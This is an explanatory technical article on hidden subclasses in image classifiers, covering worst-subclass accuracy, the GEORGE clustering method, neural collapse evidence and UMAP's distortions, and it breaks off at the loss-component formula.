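# Clustering per-class feature embeddings to recover hidden subclasses

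## Hidden subclasses and worst-subclass accuracy

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. The classes are usually coarse. "Waterbird" covers a gull over the ocean and a mallard in a wood, and "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours. A hidden subclass is a meaningful part of a class that has no label of its own in the training data. A classifier can do well on average and still fail on a hidden subclass, and without subclass labels the usual test figures do not show the failure. Some methods try to recover the missing subclasses by clustering, which groups examples that a trained neural network represents in similar ways. They then train a second network to do well on the worst of these groups. The best-known method of this kind, GEORGE, dates from 2020.

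*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the problem its usual name, hidden stratification, and its standard example, a network that reads chest X-rays. The network was trained on a public collection of 112,120 films from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist who looked through its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random film with the condition above a random film without it. The network's AUC was 0.87 over all cases, 0.94 on cases with a drain, and 0.77 on cases without one. Its positive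 predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

A chest drain is a treatment, so its presence shows that somebody has already found the collapsed lung. A treated pneumothorax is usually benign, but an untreated one can kill. The network therefore did worst on the untreated patients, who stood to gain most from it. This was not visible in the overall figure because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain.

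The radiologist found this subclass by eye, but the next one may be harder to spot. Experts can also list subclasses in advance and label the test data accordingly, but this is slow and catches only the subclasses they thought to list. Developers cannot rely on the images' metadata either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the available metadata. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that need no subclass labels.

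### Average risk and worst-subclass risk

Suppose there are n training examples. Example i has an input xᵢ (such as an image), a class label yᵢ, and an unrecorded subclass zᵢ. Each subclass belongs to exactly one class, so z determines y, but a class can contain several subclasses. The model f has to predict only the class.

When f is a neural network, its layers turn the image into a vector of numbers, and a final linear layer turns that vector into a score for each class. The vector just before the final layer is the example's features, or embedding. A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, and ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average loss:

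R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Write n_c for the number of training examples in subclass c, and R_c(f) for the average loss on those examples alone. The same quantity is then

R(f) = Σ_c (n_c/n) R_c(f)

Average accuracy weights each subclass by its size. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model could get all 56 wrong and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average training accuracy.

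The alternative is to judge a model by the subclass where it does worst:

R_worst(f) = max_c R_c(f)

The matching measure of success is worst-subclass accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one subclass. Many papers call it robust accuracy or worst-group accuracy.

Minimizing the largest group loss guards against changes in the proportions of the groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) considers every population made by mixing the same groups in new proportions. The expected loss on any such mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so a bound on the largest group loss holds for every mixture. The expected loss equals the largest group loss when the mixture consists of that group alone. In the X-ray case, a clinic that sees mostly untreated patients would get performance close to 0.77, whatever the test-set average.

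Without the z's, nobody can compute R_worst. Its value also depends entirely on which groups count as subclasses. If any set of examples qualifies, one can group the model's errors together, and every imperfect model then has a worst-group accuracy of zero. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022), the revised version of the paper that introduced GEORGE, deals with this by assuming that some underlying set of features exists in which each subclass forms its own Gaussian cloud, and that the class label reflects only some of the attributes that distinguish the clouds. The whole approach depends on this assumption, and whether real data satisfy it is an empirical question.

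### Imbalance and inherent hardness

A model can do worse on one subclass than another for different reasons. *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, a blog post by Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) on the same work, gives the example of a classifier that separates cats from dogs. The classifier may fail on a breed of cat because the training data contain few examples of it, or because the breed looks rather like a dog.

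When a subclass has few examples, the problem is imbalance. ERM gives a small subclass little weight, so a model that performs poorly on it may still have the lowest average loss. Better training can fix this, at least in principle, because a model that does well on every subclass exists, but minimizing average loss doesn't favour it. With subclass labels, one could minimize R_worst directly.

The doglike cat is a case of inherent hardness. Sohoni and colleagues define this as the smallest worst-subclass error that any model in a given family F can reach:

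hardness(F) = min over f in F of max over c of the error of f on subclass c

(The formula in their appendix describes the best classifier instead of its error, but the meaning is clear from the surrounding text.) If the images of two classes overlap, no boundary separates them, so some subclass will have errors while another may have none. Neither a different training objective nor more data of the same kind can bring the error below this minimum. A more expressive family of models can help, as can inputs that carry more information, such as a second view of the same patient.

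Rarity alone is a poor guide to which subclass a model will do badly on. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a model that classified limb X-rays as normal or abnormal. Images showing metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal class, yet the model's AUC on them was 0.98, against 0.91 overall, because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the class, but the AUC on it was 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of the degenerative cases were correctly labelled "abnormal". Bad labels don't fit neatly into either of the two causes. If the labels in the worst subclass are wrong, an objective that concentrates on that subclass will push the model harder towards the wrong answers.

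In a third dataset, of hip fractures, a model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but did worse on two small subclasses. It detected 91.1% of cervical fractures, which were 13% of the total, and 90.0% of fractures the radiologist had classed as subtle, which were 6% of the total.

The gap in the drain case probably also comes from a mixture of imbalance and inherent hardness. Most of the positive examples contain a drain, so a network can lower its average loss by detecting drains, and this imbalance causes part of the gap. But a drain is also much easier to see than a thin rim of air around a lung, and we can't tell from the two AUC figures how much of the gap would remain after better training. The natural check is to train with the true subclass labels and see whether the gap closes. It does not close on the skin lesion dataset, one of the four described below, and Sohoni and colleagues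 suspect inherent hardness is the reason.

### A worked example of imbalance

Sohoni and colleagues give a small example, with points in the plane as inputs, in which imbalance is the only difficulty. The positive class has a common subclass centred at (4, 4) and a rare one centred at (−4, 2). The negative class is the mirror image, with a common subclass at (−4, −4) and a rare one at (4, −2). Each rare subclass makes up a share α of its class. Every subclass is a round Gaussian with standard deviation α, so all four become tighter as the rare ones get rarer.

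The classifier is linear, with weights w₁ and w₂, and predicts "positive" when the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. The loss on a positive example with score s is the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), and regularization keeps the weights from growing without limit. We fix the length of the weight vector (w₁, w₂) at 1, so the score is the signed distance from the decision boundary. Because of the mirror symmetry, we only need to follow the positive class.

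When α is close to zero, the average loss comes almost entirely from the common subclass. That loss is smallest when the weights point at (4, 4), which gives w = (1, 1)/√2. The common centre then scores 8/√2, or about 5.66, while the rare centre scores (−4 + 2)/√2, or about −1.41, and is misclassified. The rare subclass is tightly clustered around its centre, so nearly all of it is misclassified too. Average accuracy is about 1 − α, and worst-subclass accuracy is about zero.

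We can now choose the weights that make the smaller of the two scores as large as possible. The scores are 4w₁ + 4w₂ for the common centre and −4w₁ + 2w₂ for the rare one. They are equal when w₂ = −4w₁, which gives the direction (−1, 4) and, at length 1, the weights (−1, 4)/√17. Both centres then have a score of 12/√17, about 2.91. The paper prints √5 instead of √17, but this doesn't affect the boundary, which depends only on the direction. The common subclass loses about half of its margin but essentially no accuracy, while the rare subclass, which was nearly all misclassified, is now nearly all classified correctly. A single straight line has all four clouds on the correct sides, so the example has almost no inherent hardness.

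The result concerns the limit as α goes to zero. With these centres, if the weights have length 1 and each cloud shrinks to a point, the minimizer of the average loss puts the rare subclass on the wrong side only when α is below roughly 0.4%. At 5%, the proportion in Waterbirds, ERM would get all four subclasses right. But Sagawa and colleagues report an ERM model on Waterbirds with 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on the worst subclass, so minimizing the average loss does not by itself explain the low accuracy on the worst subclass. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, point to networks' tendency to learn simple, prominent features first, and water is simpler to detect than the shape of a bird. The example with these centres shows how complete the failure can be, but does not establish how rare a subclass must be before it starts.

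### The four test datasets

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image datasets whose subclasses are known. The method does not use the subclass labels, but the experimenters need them to compute worst-subclass accuracy afterwards. Later work has used the same benchmarks, and the training counts below come from Garg and colleagues.

| Dataset | Class | Subclass | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
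| Waterbirds | Landbird | On land | 3,498 |
| | | On water | 184 |
| | Waterbird | On land | 56 |
| | | On water | 1,057 |
| CelebA | Not blond | Women | 71,629 |
| | | Men | 66,874 |
| | Blond | Women | 22,880 |
| | | Men | 1,387 |
| U-MNIST | Digits 0–4 | Five digits together | 24,449 |
| | Digits 5–9 | 5, 6, 7 and 9 together | 18,859 |
| | | 8 | 234 |
| ISIC | Benign | Without patch | 9,861 |
| | | With patch | 7,420 |
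| | Malignant | (not divided) | 1,843 |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. For validation and testing, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare subclasses would otherwise be too small to measure. When they report average accuracy, they weight the subclasses by their training proportions. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, over ten times as many as in the training set.

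CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, which is 0.9% of the total and 6% of the blond class. Nobody could manufacture extra test cases for CelebA, and its test set has only 180 blond men. A single image changes the accuracy on this subclass by more than half a percentage point. For a model whose true accuracy is 90%, the choice of test images alone gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, so small differences between methods on CelebA deserve little weight.

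Sohoni and colleagues created U-MNIST, or undersampled MNIST, from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. The model has to say whether a digit is below 5, and the ten digits are the subclasses. The researchers removed 95% of the 8s from the training data. They kept the 8s in the validation and test sets but gave them less weight, since removal would have left only 50 or 60. U-MNIST makes the 8s scarce but has no misleading cue that runs across both classes, such as the background in Waterbirds or a person's sex in CelebA.

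ISIC, a public archive of skin images, is the only medical dataset of the four. The task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Many of the benign images come from a study of moles in children and contain a brightly coloured patch. No malignant image has one, so a network can classify the images with patches as benign without using the lesion itself. The figures for how many benign images have patches conflict. The text of Sohoni and colleagues' paper gives 48%, a table in the same paper gives 48% as the share without patches, and the counts above imply that 43% have them. By any of these figures, the harder subclass, benign lesions without a patch, makes up about half of its class or more, so it is not rare.

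About half of the patch-free benign images show lesions that doctors needed a biopsy to diagnose. These cases, which the paper calls "histopathology", form a second, finer subclass and are difficult for people too. The metric on ISIC is AUC rather than accuracy, computed for each benign subclass against all malignant images.

### The procedure in outline

GEORGE first trains a network with ERM on the class labels alone and computes the features of every training example. It reduces these features to one or two dimensions and clusters them separately within each class. Each example's cluster number stands in for its unknown subclass label z. GEORGE then trains a second network with group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the highest average loss of any group, using the clusters as the groups. It keeps the version of this second network with the best worst-cluster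 accuracy on validation data, so no step requires a subclass label.

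## Why features trained on coarse labels still separate subclasses

Clustering can recover a subclass only if the first network gives its examples different features from the rest of the class. ERM does not directly reward this. A network could map every waterbird to one vector and every landbird to another, and it would classify perfectly with features that contain no information about the background. We therefore need to explain why real networks keep subclasses apart, and GEORGE depends on the conditions under which they do.

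### The accuracy-gap argument

Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a network is more accurate on one subclass of a class than on another, the two subclasses must have different feature distributions. The network's final layer receives only the features, so its accuracy would be the same on both subclasses if their distributions were the same.

A model that is more accurate on one subclass than another partly separates the two. If a class has two subclasses of equal size, and the model's training accuracy is x on one and a lower y on the other, the stronger subclass makes up x/(x + y) of the examples the model gets right, and the weaker one makes up (1 − y)/(2 − x − y) of those it gets wrong. With accuracies of 90% and 60%, these shares are 60% and 80%, compared with 50% each for a random split. If the accuracies are 100% and 0%, the boundary between the classes also separates the subclasses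 perfectly.

We can restate this as a lower bound on how well the features separate the subclasses. A rule that guesses "stronger subclass" for every correctly classified point and "weaker subclass" for every error is right for (1 + x − y)/2 of the class, which is 65% in the example. A rule that uses the full feature vector can do at least as well, and perhaps much better, because this one uses only which side of the boundary a point falls on.

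The 80% figure assumes equally large subclasses. Suppose the weaker subclass makes up only 5% of its class and the accuracies stay at 90% and 60%. Its errors then amount to 2% of the class, compared with 9.5% for the common subclass. The weaker subclass therefore accounts for about 17% of the errors, more than three times its share of the class but still a small minority. Subclasses can also differ in distribution without forming separate clusters. They can form one continuous cloud that straddles the boundary, with the weaker one lying further across, so that a clustering algorithm has no natural place to split them.

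When the network is equally accurate on both subclasses, x equals y and the bound drops to 50%, which is chance, so the subclasses may lie far apart or overlap. This case matters even though GEORGE is meant to find subclasses that do badly, because GEORGE clusters the features of training examples, and large networks often classify all of their training examples correctly. Both accuracies are then 100% on the training set, however wide the gap on new images. If the training features of such a network still separate the subclasses, the accuracy gap can't be the reason.

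### Neural collapse

Research on the late stages of training suggests that such a network might leave nothing to cluster. If training continues after the network has reached zero training error, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, the mean of the class. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The usual measure is

NC₁ = (1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

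Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class mean, averaged over the classes, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. The superscript ⁺ denotes a pseudoinverse, which acts like division for matrices. NC₁ therefore measures the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, and it goes to zero under collapse.

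Many of the proofs that collapse occurs use a simplified model, the "unconstrained features model", which treats each feature vector as a free variable that training can set to anything. The images play no part in these proofs, so the predicted collapse is the same whatever a class contains. More recent theory is closer to real networks. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) states its main result in its title. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) take the data into account and prove that gradient training of a three-layer network on squared error reaches solutions with a small training loss and vanishing variation within classes. In a fully collapsed network, training images of a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water have identical features, so GEORGE could not tell them apart.

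Real networks often stop well short of complete collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites the 2020 measurements, in which the ratio was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for collapse on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. They expected to find it because their hypothesis depended on it, but it did not seem to occur within the standard number of training epochs (passes through the training data). Their image model was a pretrained ResNet-50, the architecture GEORGE also uses on Waterbirds and CelebA. Complete collapse therefore probably does not limit GEORGE on those datasets, though Hill and colleagues also cite earlier work in which collapse made the groups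 less separable.

Subclasses can still be recoverable when NC₁ is very small. NC₁ compares the spread of a class with the distance to other classes, but GEORGE clusters each class separately. If every distance within a class shrinks by a factor of a thousand, the clusters stay the same under k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around k centres. Recovery depends on whether the remaining variation follows the subclasses or is just noise.

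### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on the five merged labels until it converged, and checked that neural collapse had occurred.

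Next they computed the average squared distance between the features of every pair of original classes. The distances within each original class shrank early in training, and the distances between the two halves of a merged class shrank only later. At the end, with the training error at zero, airplanes were still closer to other airplanes than to dogs, whereas complete collapse of their merged class would have made those distances equal.

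The researchers then tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels. They reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together. They then ran k-means with two clusters within each merged class, which gave ten reconstructed labels. They trained a linear classifier on the original features to predict these labels and tested it on the ten original classes. Because k-means doesn't identify which class each cluster represents, they tried every way of matching clusters to classes and reported the best result. The classifier reached more than 93% accuracy on the test images, close to the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the same features with the true labels and of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes from the start.

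The two halves of a merged class still formed visible clusters after Yang and colleagues trained the network for 1,000 epochs. In the reverse experiment, they randomly split each of the ten classes in two and trained on the resulting 20 labels. The features first moved towards ten clusters, and traces of the ten original classes remained at the end of training. Both the images and the labels shape the features, but the images influence them first.

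This result covers a case that the accuracy-gap argument leaves out, because the two halves of a merged class separated without any gap in performance between them. But the test was easy for clustering because the researchers knew that each merged class had two equally large parts, whereas GEORGE has to find subclasses that may make up 5% of a class. The 93% is also a classifier's accuracy on new images. It doesn't measure the share of training images that were assigned to the right cluster, because a linear classifier can average out some wrong labels.

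Yang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The inputs come from four Gaussian clouds whose centres lie at right angles to each other. Two clouds are labelled +1 and the other two −1. With high probability, after a suitable number of training steps, two points from the same cloud have much more similar hidden features than two points from different clouds with the same label.

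In the proof, the separation comes from the random starting weights. Each neuron begins slightly aligned with some of the centres and slightly opposed to others. For the clouds labelled +1, training strengthens alignments that start positive and shrinks those that start negative towards zero. A neuron that starts aligned with cloud 1 and opposed to cloud 2 will therefore respond mainly to cloud 1. With enough neurons, it is very likely that at least an eighth of them start this way, and together they keep the clouds apart.

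The theorem requires the number of training examples to be well below the cube root of the input dimension. For CIFAR images, that would mean fewer than 15 examples, far fewer than are used in practice. The theorem also covers only the part of training when the neurons' responses are still small. It plausibly explains how the separation arises, but not why it persists after the training error reaches zero.

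### Which subclasses stay apart

Real classes usually group things that resemble each other, unlike a merged class of airplanes and dogs, so their subclasses separate less clearly. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, which its makers sorted into 20 natural groups of five, such as "aquatic mammals". When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these 20 labels, only some of the subclasses separated. In one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs and lobsters overlapped, while the other three kinds were easier to tell apart. When they instead merged the 100 classes into 20 groups at random, the subclasses separated much better.

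They found the same dependence on similarity in artificial data. They trained a small network on eight Gaussian clouds of 500 points each, merged in pairs, and divided the average squared distance between the two clouds in a pair by the average squared distance within a cloud. A ratio of 1 means that no structure is left. The ratio rose with the distance between the clouds, the number of input dimensions and the number of hidden neurons. When they made some pairs from similar clouds, those pairs showed structure only once their two clouds were far enough apart.

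Work on larger images provides similar but less direct evidence. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on ImageNet with only 2 to 64 very broad labels. They compared the networks' arrangement of 1,854 kinds of object with people's judgments of how similar those objects are. For 82% of the objects, a network trained on eight labels matched people's judgments better than one trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Its features formed separate groups for animals, food and vehicles, although none of its labels named these categories. Coarse labels also led to high agreement with people in three modern architectures.

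This is only weak evidence that clustering would recover subclasses. Mehta and Bonner measured how well networks agreed with people about similarity, not whether features formed clusters within a class. For each network, they used the layer that agreed best with people on a separate set of objects, which may not be the layer that GEORGE uses. They also note that fine-grained recognition must require learning more than a handful of broad categories. Broad differences survive training on coarse labels, but finer ones may not, which is consistent with both their results and the CIFAR-100 experiment.

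The subclasses in Waterbirds and CelebA also differ in a cue that helps predict the class label. In Waterbirds the background usually matches the bird, so a network lowers its average loss by encoding the background. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network that can use either a simple misleading feature or a more complex reliable one. In its experiments the network kept the misleading feature after learning the reliable one, and in some of them separate groups of neurons carried the two features. If larger networks behave the same way, their features should still show the background even when their predictions no longer depend on it much. This reasoning does not apply to the 8s in U-MNIST, which can stay apart only because they look different.

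The training loss also affects whether subclasses stay separate. Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to pull together the features of examples that share a class label and push them away from those of examples with different labels, so it works directly against the separation of subclasses. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained a linear model with this loss on artificial data with two classes of two subclasses each. After 45 epochs, the test examples formed a distinct group for each subclass, but with further training the groups within each class merged.

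They also prove that a low loss does not by itself force subclasses to merge. With some models that minimize this loss, a linear classifier can identify the subclass of new examples almost perfectly. But the minimizer with the smallest weights erases the subclass information, and they argue that gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions drives models towards this outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) also treats collapse as a frequent result of training with this loss.

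Collapse is not inevitable, however. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a contrastive model trained on about 952,000 biological categories, whose features preserve variation within a species in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. The paper notes that earlier analyses of collapse usually assume fewer classes than feature dimensions, an assumption this model does not meet. For a binary task like GEORGE's, the results of Xue and colleagues are probably the better guide. In both their experiment and the CIFAR-10 one, subclass structure appeared early in training, so features saved before the end may be better for clustering.

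### What the first network changes

A network's architecture can determine whether its features form subclass clusters. Sohoni and colleagues compared two small networks on the digits 0 to 4 of U-MNIST, which share one label. The five digits form clearly visible clusters in the features of LeNet5, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They are much less separated in the features of LeNet 300-100, which has only fully connected layers. The comparison is based on plots, without a numerical measure of separation. The separation in LeNet5's features is still striking, because collapse usually goes furthest on MNIST.

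Sohoni and colleagues base their explanation on a model of the data in which a fixed function turns hidden features into an image. The first network must be able to undo that function to recover the features, and a convolutional network is presumably better suited to this for images. But convolution alone does not guarantee that the subclasses stay separate. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Yang and colleagues, a DenseNet-121 kept the merged classes apart, as the ResNet did, but a VGG network, which is also convolutional, did not separate them even early in training. They leave the reason open. A developer who replaces one standard architecture with another can therefore lose the separation between subclasses without seeing any sign of it in the overall accuracy.

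Training settings also have an effect, though the evidence is less clear. Yang and colleagues trained their ResNet with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, which penalizes large weights. All nine combinations reached a very low training error except the one with the highest learning rate and strongest weight decay. Some combinations produced clearer subclass structure than others, but the researchers give no rule for choosing among them. Weight decay made no difference on their artificial Gaussian data.

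Sohoni and colleagues use much stronger regularization for a different purpose. On Waterbirds, they raise the weight decay from 0.0001 to 1 and cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001. On CelebA, they raise the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 and cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. They find that these changes push examples further apart along the loss component, which is the single coordinate perpendicular to the decision boundary. GEORGE clusters examples by this component on both datasets.

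Sohoni and colleagues do not analyse why, but the accuracy-gap argument suggests a reason. A network under such tight restraint can't fit unusual training examples individually, so waterbirds on land are likely to stay on the wrong side of the boundary, or close to it, even in the training set. The clustering can then use the accuracy gap that a fully fitted network would hide. This information is crude because, as they acknowledge, clustering this one coordinate amounts to picking out the examples that the network got wrong or nearly wrong.

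Rare examples may still be identifiable in other ways after a network has fitted its training data. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) identifies them from a signal measured in the network at the end of ordinary training, without subclass labels or early stopping. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training data with this signal raised worst-subclass accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true subclass labels were used.

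The features do not have to come from a network trained on the task. Sohoni and colleagues also tried clustering features from BiT, a ResNet-50 pretrained on a very large collection of images. On CelebA this raised GEORGE's worst-subclass accuracy from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% of oracle group DRO, which uses the true subclass labels, while overall accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.5%. Most of the gain came from better clusters. With the task network's features, the cluster that best matched blond men was mostly women and only about 14% blond men. With BiT it was about 93% blond men, although it captured 68% of them instead of 88%. On the other three datasets BiT did worse than the task network's features, and on the handwritten digits the 8s never formed their own cluster. Large-scale pretraining apparently produces features that separate men's and women's faces very well, but the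 other tasks seem to need features learned from their own labels. Without subclass labels, a developer would also have had trouble telling when to use BiT, because even on CelebA its clusters had lower silhouette scores than the task network's.

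## Reducing the features before clustering

On three of its four datasets, GEORGE uses a ResNet-50, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers. Before clustering, Sohoni and colleagues reduce these either with UMAP, a general-purpose algorithm, or by keeping only the loss component, the coordinate perpendicular to the decision boundary. This choice largely determines which subclasses the method can find.

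### Why long feature vectors are hard to cluster

Clustering depends on some distances being clearly shorter than others, but distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each example has d independent Gaussian features with standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two examples has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of 2√(2d). With two features, both are 4. With 2,048 features, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is 128, or about 3% of the mean.

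Shifting half of the examples by six standard deviations along one feature separates the two halves almost perfectly on that feature. It also adds 36 to the average squared distance between examples in different halves. In two dimensions this is nine times the original mean of 4, but in 2,048 dimensions it is less than a third of the ordinary variation in squared distance. Real features are correlated and behave as if they had fewer dimensions, so they hide the separation less.

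Long vectors also slow the clustering down. On CelebA, the clustering stage took 46 minutes with 2,048 unreduced features from the pretrained BiT network, including the time to compute them, and 17 minutes in the standard version. GEORGE tries about 20 clusterings per dataset and scores each one using pairwise distances, so the time spent computing each distance adds up. It usually clusters with a Gaussian mixture, which requires estimating a covariance matrix for every cluster. With 2,048 features, each matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries, but Waterbirds has only 1,113 training images of waterbirds. For the BiT features, Sohoni and colleagues used k-means, which requires no covariances.

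They report that UMAP usually improved their results. With BiT, however, the raw 2,048-dimensional features clustered somewhat better than the reduced ones, so that many dimensions do not always prevent good clustering.

### How UMAP works

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) describes a two-stage algorithm. The first stage builds a graph that links each example to its k nearest neighbours, and the second arranges the examples in a few dimensions so that linked ones lie close together.

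Write d(i, j) for the distance between examples i and j, and ρᵢ for the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The link from i to a neighbour j has the weight

p(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP sets the scale σᵢ separately for each example so that the weights of its k nearest neighbours add up to log₂ k. With k = 10, the total is 3.32, however near or far the neighbours are.

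Because each example has its own scale, the weight from i to j can differ from the weight from j to i. UMAP merges the two into

pᵢⱼ = p(i→j) + p(j→i) − p(i→j) p(j→i)

If we read the weights as probabilities of independent links, this is the probability that at least one of them exists.

In the second stage, each example gets a position yᵢ on a low-dimensional map. The similarity of two positions is

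qᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ)

where a and b depend on a setting called the minimum distance, which controls how tightly points can pack together. The aim is to make the map similarities match the graph weights by minimizing the cross-entropy

Σ [pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) log((1 − pᵢⱼ)/(1 − qᵢⱼ))]

The first term penalizes placing strongly linked examples far apart, and the second penalizes placing unlinked examples close together. In practice, UMAP repeatedly pulls linked points together and pushes each point away from a few others chosen at random. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) finds that this procedure does not minimize the stated loss. When the data already formed a flat ring and the layout started from the true positions, UMAP still widened the ring and added curves to it.

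GEORGE runs UMAP with 10 neighbours, a minimum distance of 0 and two output dimensions. According to McInnes and colleagues, UMAP loses structure smaller than the neighbourhood, so using few neighbours makes sense for finding rare subclasses such as the 8s in U-MNIST. But it can also turn noise into apparent structure, as it did when McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube. The minimum distance of 0 lets linked points pack tightly, which makes the clusters on the map look compact.

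### What UMAP distorts

The first stage removes most of the information about density. If every distance around a group of examples doubles, ρ and σ double too, and the weights stay the same. *ScaleMAP* (2026) demonstrates this on artificial data. UMAP drew three Gaussian clouds with equal numbers of points at the same size, even though their spreads differed. It drew three X shapes of equal extent at sizes proportional to their numbers of points. A cluster's area on the map therefore shows how many examples it has, but little about how varied they are.

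Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured the distortions in gene-expression data from individual cells. As is usual in that field, they first applied principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions of greatest variance, and then used UMAP or the similar t-SNE to reach two dimensions. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction and found that, on average, a cell kept at most roughly 14 of them. For groups of cells that were all about equally far apart in the original data, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group was 4 to 200 times higher on the maps. Apparent differences in density between two sets of cells appeared and disappeared as they changed the number of neighbours from 5 to 50.

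Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions. Chari and Pachter cite a theoretical result that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. Clustering doesn't need accurate distances as long as members of the same group stay together, so their most relevant test for GEORGE is predicting a cell's label from the labels of its 50 nearest neighbours. The predictions were consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the same data. They advise researchers to cluster in the higher-dimensional space.

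In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that these measurements are too limited. They agree that the maps do not preserve distances, but argue that better measures of neighbourhood and class preservation show that the maps contain real biological information. This is a fair defence of using the maps to look at data, but it does not show that they are a better input for clustering than the original features.

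*Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) makes a more direct case for UMAP. It used DBSCAN, which joins points into a cluster when a chain of close neighbours connects them. On one artificial dataset, DBSCAN found the correct clusters over a much wider range of settings after UMAP than before it, even though UMAP had lost most of the geometry. But DBSCAN uses only the connections between points. GEORGE's Gaussian mixtures also use the shapes of clusters, and its silhouette scores use the distances between them, both of which UMAP distorts.

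UMAP can also create clusters that the data do not contain. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) compared UMAP's map of a real dataset with its map of an artificial one whose points were all nearly the same distance apart, and the two looked much the same. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) notes that runs with identical settings can give different maps, and that a silhouette score computed on a map cannot show whether a cluster is an artifact. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP tends to put some close neighbours far apart when mapping handwritten digits. Of these papers, only *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) looked at features from a trained network, one that decodes radio signals. It suggests that UMAP may have split continuous variation into separate clusters with no physical meaning.

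A clear gap in a UMAP plot is therefore weak evidence of a real subclass, and GEORGE has no subclass labels to check it against. This may not matter much when the subclasses are far apart in the original features. On ISIC, benign images with and without a coloured patch fell into different clusters more than 99% of the time. A subtler subclass would be easier to lose or to confuse with an artifact.

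### The loss component

The alternative to UMAP uses the first network's own decision rule. Let h be the feature vector of an example. The final layer of a two-class network computes the scores w₁·h + b₁ and w₂·h + b₂ and predicts the class with the higher score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the scores are equal, and the vector w = w₁ − w₂ is perpendicular to it. Sohoni and colleagues define the loss component only in words. As a formula, it is

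u = (w·h) / ‖w‖

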